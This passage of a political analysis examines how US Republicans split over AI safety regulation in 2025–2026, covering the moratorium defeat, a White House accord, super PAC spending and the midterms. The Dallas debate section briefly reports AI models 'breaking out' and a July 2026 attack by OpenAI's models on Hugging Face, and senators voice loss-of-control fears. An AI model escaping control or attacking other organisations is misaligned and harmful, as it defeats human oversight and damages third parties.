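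The argument that regulation protects incumbents is strongest against licences, which a government can easily turn into a barrier to entry, and weaker against rules that apply only to the largest developers. The donations to Leading the Future also complicate it. Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, which makes sense for investors in start-ups. But Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million, which is an odd choice if regulation would clearly protect OpenAI.

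Competition with China is a good reason for the US not to halt AI development alone, but it doesn't justify rejecting every rule. Protecting models from theft makes it harder for China to catch up. Testing them for dangerous abilities causes some delay, though much less than a halt would.

Sacks raised a different objection in September 2026, when the leaders of several AI companies asked for a slowdown. According to Bolt (2026), in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*, he asked why they needed the government's permission to slow down. That is a fair question for anyone who warns of disaster and keeps building. The usual answer is that a company that slows down alone loses customers and staff to its rivals, while the danger remains. A rule that binds all the companies removes that disadvantage, at least within one country.

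This dispute reached a conservative audience in Dallas on 9 September, when Joe Lonsdale, a technology investor and co-founder of the defence software company Palantir, debated Joe Allen at an event called Forum. The debate took place a few minutes before Trump spoke at the Republican midterm convention across town. Smith (2026), in *AI loses a Dallas debate*, described the crowd as "hard-right". Allen told them that data centres were incubators for "algorithmic immigrants" that had "already broken out and invaded other companies". He was probably referring to the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's models on the AI company Hugging Face.

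Allen had explained loss of control in the language of border security. AI lost, according to the headline. A room of activists is weak evidence of what Republican voters in general think, but Lonsdale, who was speaking for the wing of the party with far more money, could not count on the room's sympathy.

Conservative writers disagree about whether the two sides can stay together. A City Journal essay compares them to the libertarians and traditionalists who built the modern conservative movement, and argues that each still needs the other. The New Atlantis' *The Tech–Trad Alliance* says the partnership is over and the technology industry's priorities now prevail. Nicastro also thinks the techno-optimists are winning, partly because the Skeptics have no positive vision.

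### The split of September 2026

The pro-business middle had to take a position sooner than it wanted. In early September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. A senior colleague who stayed put the odds of that above 10%. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported the idea.

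Trump answered two days later in posts quoted in ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). He called the idea of AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" a hoax and said a "SICK conspiracy" against AI pleased only China. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He accepted some control over AI companies, as long as the president exercised it, and boasted that his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things.

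Nicastro (2026) observed in *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?* that the president's allies quickly settled on beating China as their main argument and on effective altruism as their villain. Opponents of AI safety could therefore still use the field's old reputation against it.

Senate Majority Leader John Thune took a different position on the same day as Trump's posts. Asked whether AI threatened humanity's existence, he said it carried "potential consequential risks" and that guardrails on frontier models "make sense to me". Kight, Nichols and Santaliz (2026) reported in *Thune sees role for Congress on AI* that he was preparing, with the Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar, to reintroduce a bill that would force frontier AI companies to guard against catastrophic risks and accept federal oversight. Thune also wanted a "light touch", spoke of a race with China and complained that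 some people always dwell on the worst case.

More than a dozen Republican lawmakers then told the news channel MS NOW that they took the risks seriously. Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026) gives their comments, which vary a good deal:

- Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana described loss of control most directly. He feared systems that became like "an independent species" and "no longer work for us".
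- Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina said the danger was "a real thing" and that anyone telling Trump otherwise should look at what Anthropic had seen.
- Hawley and Representative Nick Langworthy of New York argued that Congress had a legitimate role in regulating AI.
- Representative Ralph Norman of South Carolina said only that he did not consider the concerns a hoax.
- Senator Kevin Cramer of North Dakota called Trump's stance "the least popular position in America", which is a judgement about voters and not about AI.

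About 270 Republicans sat in Congress at the time, so a dozen or so is a small minority, though many of the others may not have been asked. It was still a change from December 2025, when Trump signed an order against state AI laws. Beecher Local's *GOP lawmakers silent on Trump's EO punishing state AI guardrails* (2025) found that no AI-cautious Republican in Congress had condemned the order by the following afternoon.

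Other Republicans thought the companies were after money. In Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026), Cruz said he saw "rent-seeking by giant companies" that wanted the government to lock in their dominance. Senator Rick Scott of Florida said businesses that had asked him for regulation when he was governor really wanted to avoid competition. He added that people with families shouldn't build something that would kill them. Trump had made almost the opposite complaint, that the executives were asking for rules that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". Strict rules might ruin some companies and protect others, so the two complaints conflict only if they are about the same company.

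Despite suspicion of the companies, Cruz worked with Thune on the frontier AI bill. He has long wanted a federal standard to replace state laws, which may explain his interest. If the bill came to a vote, Cruz could support it for that reason, Thune for its protection against advanced threats, and Hawley because he distrusts the industry. They could then easily disagree about how strictly to enforce it.

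House Speaker Mike Johnson defended Trump, saying the president had only denied that everyone would be dead in ten years. Johnson conceded that "we may need to do something", but the House went into recess that week until after the midterms. Before leaving, it passed a bill that addressed the cost of electricity for data centres but not loss of control over AI. Voters had given members a clear reason to act on data centres. In a Heatmap News poll cited by INODS UNVEIL, opposition to a new data centre nearby rose from 42% in August 2025 to 75% a year later.

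## Has the approach worked so far?

Two years after the 2024 election, Congress has passed no law requiring companies to test frontier AI for dangerous abilities. People who favour working with Republicans can point to one big victory, the 2025 defeat of a proposed moratorium on state AI laws, and to Republican lawmakers who now talk about AI risk in public. It is hard to say how much of this came from outreach, because over the same period conservatives also read about chatbots harming children, saw data centres planned near their homes, and heard some heads of AI companies say the technology was dangerous.

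### Defeating the moratorium

House Republicans put the ten-year moratorium in the 2025 budget bill. According to Woolf, they did it so quietly that opposition grew only after the House passed the bill. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia voted for the bill and later said she had not known it contained the moratorium.

Republicans held 53 Senate seats and could pass a budget bill without Democrats. If every Democrat opposed the moratorium, its supporters could lose at most three Republicans. Josh Hawley, Rand Paul of Kentucky and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin opposed it, and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was a possible fourth.

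On 27 June, 17 Republican governors (2025) wrote to the leaders of both chambers of Congress. They praised the budget bill but warned that one small part of it threatened to "undo all the work states have done" to protect people from the misuse of AI. Axios' *Republican governors want state AI pause out of budget bill* (2025) shows that the governor of Tennessee signed. Inside Privacy also counted 40 state attorneys general, as well as legislators from all 50 states, among the opponents of that provision.

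Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main defender in the Senate, then offered Blackburn a compromise. It cut the ban to five years and exempted some state laws, including those on child sexual abuse material and on using a person's likeness without consent, according to the Washington Examiner's *Republican deal to limit AI regulations in GOP megabill falls apart*. Blackburn agreed, but advocacy groups argued that Tennessee would still lose its protections for children and artists through a loophole, Axios (2025) reported. Steve Bannon and others complained to her office. She withdrew from the deal and joined Democrats in moving to remove the moratorium, and the Senate agreed by 99 votes to 1.

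The opposition was weaker than that margin suggests. The contest had been over a handful of Republicans, and even Cruz voted to remove the provision once he had lost. Advocacy groups probably deserve some credit for attacking the loophole when a single senator mattered so much.

Conservatives did much of the remaining work to defeat the ban. *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban*, an Associated Press story published by Broadband Breakfast, describes weeks of campaigning by governors, lawmakers, think tanks and activists. One activist, Mike Davis, said he had texted Trump to urge him to stay neutral despite pressure from David Sacks and others. The governors wanted to keep their powers and existing laws, and would probably have objected without any outreach from AI safety advocates. Outreach may have helped these people act together, but the vote isn't evidence that anyone had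 persuaded them about the risk of losing control of AI.

When the ban returned in November 2025, it openly split Republicans, according to Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*. Congress kept it out of the annual defence bill, and Trump then issued his own order against state AI laws.

### A bargain that advocates rejected

People can block a bill together without agreeing on what they would accept instead. That became a problem in 2026, when Representatives Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, published a draft of nearly 300 pages called the Great American AI Act. According to Leicht's *The Flood*, the draft offered AI safety advocates a federal version of the most ambitious state laws on frontier AI, with better enforcement, and more money for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the renamed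 US AI Safety Institute. In exchange, AI companies would get preemption of many state laws on AI development.

Prominent AI safety groups rejected the draft. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which has ties to the Public First network, ran ads against Trahan. By Leicht's account, the ads left out the safety rules and linked preemption to civil rights violations, murders and school shootings. One ad ended with images of a candlelight vigil for dead children.

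Leicht thinks the groups expected a better deal later, as the public paid more attention to AI and states passed more laws, and had also committed themselves to the alliance that beat the moratorium. That alliance ranged from committed Democrats to the populist right. Its members, including child safety groups and unions, joined to protect state laws, and most would never give those laws up for narrow rules on catastrophic risk, so the alliance is good at blocking bills but bad at bargaining over them.

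Leicht admits he likes the draft, and he doubts that it would have passed anyway. He worries more that politicians who care about frontier safety but disagree with the coalition on other questions might now expect "a stern talking to and an ad to go with it".

The episode is awkward for the strategy of working with Republicans, because advocates were going to disappoint some of them whatever they did about the draft. Obernolte was willing to put frontier safety rules into federal law, which is what advocates had hoped a Republican would do. But he required preemption of state laws in exchange. Trump and Cruz want preemption, while Hawley and many Republican governors resist it.

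Leicht's remedy is to build more organisations, each able to speak to a different political camp. A right-wing presidential candidate might listen to a donor who cares about AI safety, but not to one with roots in the Democratic establishment. A left-wing populist would avoid any group with ties to AI companies. Passing safety rules in the Senate takes 60 votes, so somebody has to explain the same rules to politicians in each camp in terms their own voters accept. He considers this urgent because AI company employees are about to become rich as their companies go public, and many will want to spend on politics. If they all give to a few groups linked to effective altruism, opponents will find those groups easy to attack.

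Leicht would rather give politicians in every camp a message that works for them before spending more on any one of them. As he describes the case for a single coalition, its supporters expect Democrats to lead on regulating technology and believe no Democrat can win a majority against unions, child safety groups and public opinion. They conclude that advocates should join that coalition and concentrate their money. Leicht replies that money does little in fiercely contested races. He accepts that separate groups would sometimes fight one another in Congress, but thinks this might even help, since nobody yet knows which safety policy is best.

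The bet on time looks better than it did when Leicht wrote. Alarm about AI rose sharply in September, and Thune began preparing his frontier AI bill. The election result also partly favours a coalition led by Democrats, who can write a bill in the new House but will still need Republican votes in the Senate.

### The White House accord

Trump acted before Congress did. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reported that in mid-September some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards. On 29 September, Trump announced that he and the leaders of AI companies had signed an accord. It would include internal and external reviews of the technology, according to Scripps News' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI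 execs feted at White House* (2026) reported that Johnson appeared at the event and pledged "steady hands" but did not pledge legislation.

The accord's external reviews resemble what AI safety advocates had requested for years, so the advocates may have influenced it indirectly. But Scripps News and Roll Call describe an agreement between the president and company leaders. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia stood beside Trump at the announcement, and Musk had endorsed slower development earlier that month. People with that access did not need an advocacy group to introduce them. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, which was a warning to the general public rather than an approach to Republicans, had also created much of the pressure. Only the people who negotiated the accord could say whether earlier briefings from advocates made a difference.

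The accord is also weaker than a law. A company can abandon a voluntary promise, and a later president can lose interest in it.

### The midterm elections

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). The two dominant networks were Leading the Future, which sided with the industry, and Public First, which supported stronger safeguards. Each ran separate arms for Democrats and Republicans.

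Public First's parent nonprofit, Public First Action, presents itself as bipartisan. Its co-founder Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman, said of AI oversight, "This isn't a partisan issue" (Arizona Capitol Times, 2026). The group's $15 million Republican project began in July with more than $7 million of advertising for lawmakers such as Hawley and Tom Cotton, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026). The group planned further ads for a dozen Republicans who had backed tighter controls on semiconductors and other sensitive technology, and for members who had kept preemption out of the defence bill. Hawley was not up for election in 2026, so the group spent at least some of this money to reward an ally rather than to win a seat.

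The network's super PACs leaned towards Democrats. Figures in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) show about $19 million going to the Democratic arm and about $8 million to the Republican one. Much of the difference came from one Democratic primary in New York, where Public First spent about $15 million supporting Alex Bores, co-author of the state's frontier AI law. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him, and he lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety.

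Most Republicans supported by either network in November's closest races lost (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The table uses figures from Sataua and from White (2026, *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*). It also includes the Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group outside both networks.

| Republican | Race | Backer | Spending in support | Result |
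|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pete Ricketts | Nebraska, Senate | Public First | $263,000 (primary) | Won |
| Scott Singer | Florida, 25th District | Public First | $857,000 | Lost |
| Rhett Marques | Alabama, 2nd District | Public First | $960,000 (primary) | Lost |
| Darline Graham | South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future and a pro-data-centre super PAC | $4.8 million | Lost |
| Aaron Flint | Montana, 1st District | Leading the Future | $590,000 | Lost |
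| Laurie Buckhout | North Carolina, 1st District | Leading the Future | $509,000 (primary) | Lost |
| Mike Rogers | Michigan, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future | Just over $1 million | Lost |
| Susan Collins | Maine, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future | $810,000 | Lost |
| Ashley Hinson | Iowa, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future | $171,000 | Lost |

Public First did better in Colorado, where it spent $600,000 against the Republican incumbent, Gabe Evans, who lost to the Democrat Manny Rutinel. But these results are almost no evidence about the strategy, because Democrats won about 40 more House seats than in 2024, and Republicans in close races lost whether their backers wanted more AI regulation or less. Ricketts was the exception, but Public First helped him only in the primary, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*. In the general election, a cryptocurrency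 network spent $13.5 million against his opponent.

The campaigns also did not test a message about AI. Koltai found that many of the networks' ads never mentioned it. Public First's arms praised or criticised Trump depending on which voters they were addressing. The networks also avoided difficult contests after the New York primary. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

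Election results are a poor measure of whether the strategy has worked because it aims to change how Republicans vote in office, although candidates must win before they can vote for a safety bill.

In Florida, the industry's network backed a Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, while Public First backed his Republican opponent, so neither camp supported only one party. Elsewhere, supporters of regulation used AI as an issue to attack Republicans. Tomorrow Together, a Democratic super PAC, spent $2.5 million on ads against Senators Jon Husted of Ohio and Roger Marshall of Kansas (Gold, 2026, *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans*). Both senators lost. Republicans who watched this had some reason to see regulation as a Democratic campaign theme, whatever Public First told them.

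In Kansas, the Alliance for a Better Future took the other side and ran an ad for Marshall. White calls it a "conservative AI group" and lists its defeats alongside the industry's. The ad praised AI and warned that Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would regulate it "for their benefit". Yet the alliance wants tougher rules. Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules* (2026) describes it as a coalition of conservative groups and child safety advocates, with the Heritage Foundation among its members. Its name is also easy to confuse with that of the Alliance for the Future, a different group that opposes regulation.

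The alliance's position makes sense for conservatives who want guardrails but do not trust Democrats to write them. It grew out of earlier fights over children's safety online, so it is better evidence that conservatives reached these views independently than that AI safety advocates persuaded them. Its ad also suggests how hard a joint bill could be, since two groups that both wanted AI safeguards spent money on opposite sides of one Senate race.

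Some Republicans drew a different lesson from their defeat. Two days after the election, Trump's former press secretary published an op-ed, *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026* (Spicer, 2026), urging the party to write the president's accord into law and so win the issue by 2028. Such a law would give advocates something more lasting than a voluntary promise if it kept the external reviews and made them binding. Spicer's argument was about winning elections, so Republicans could accept it without agreeing with advocates about extinction. Defeat may have given some Republicans a stronger motive to act than two years of briefings did.

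### Public opinion and the old label

Voters were angry about AI in 2026, but mostly about things that affected them directly. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that opposition to data centres helped shape key races. That anger can make politicians willing to regulate the industry, but it doesn't necessarily create demand for tests of dangerous abilities.

The Alliance for a Better Future released a poll of likely voters when it launched in March. According to its *Pro-Innovation, Pro-Family Organization Launches To Fight for AI Safeguards* (2026), 83% were concerned about the development of AI, and 81% favoured safeguards, while 10% favoured leaving companies unrestricted. The release said that Republican primary voters in particular supported guardrails, but gave no separate figures for them. The wording of the poll also helped the alliance's case. One question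 asked voters to choose between a candidate who wanted to protect the public, especially minors, from harmful content and a candidate who said the US could not restrict AI because China would get ahead. The first won by 77% to 13%, but few real candidates would describe themselves the way the second was described.

Polls like this cannot show whether Republicans trust AI safety more when a conservative explains it. Testing that would take an experiment in which different messengers present the same proposal to similar groups of voters, much as Merkley and Stecula tested party cues on climate change.

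The reaction to Coxon's resignation gives a rougher indication of the field's reputation. Coxon announced it on 8 September in a thread that drew more than 170 million views. Within days, many accounts on X were attacking AI safety groups as left-wing, a "doomer cult" or fronts for effective altruists. Johnston (2026) collected over 10,000 posts from this period and the preceding months for *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, an article in the newsletter Model Republic. Johnston sorted the attacks into nine types, all of which rose sharply after the resignation. Many of the attacks came from accounts tied to Leading the Future, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz or the White House.

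Johnston found the posts by searching for keywords, so the number measures how much people posted on these themes, not how many posts were coordinated. Spontaneous disagreement would also produce a sudden rise in posts after a famous resignation. Some of the busiest critics had no known ties to the industry, and a few were on the left. The Model Republic article also takes a side, since it defends AI safety groups and aims to show that their accusers are the ones behind a paid campaign. But Johnston concedes that well-funded groups promote concern about AI risk and deserve scrutiny.

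Recruiting conservatives has not stopped the accusation. In July, the conservative website Townhall published *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers* (Curtis, 2026), which made it against AI's critics on the right. Public First Action is open to a related attack because it received $40 million from Anthropic, a company many on the right already distrust.

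Leicht expected the "effective altruist" label to lose its force as more kinds of people began to worry about AI. He thought opponents would struggle to apply it to the administration's own security hawks, such as Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official. In September, a Pentagon account posted that America wanted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and the White House shared the post.
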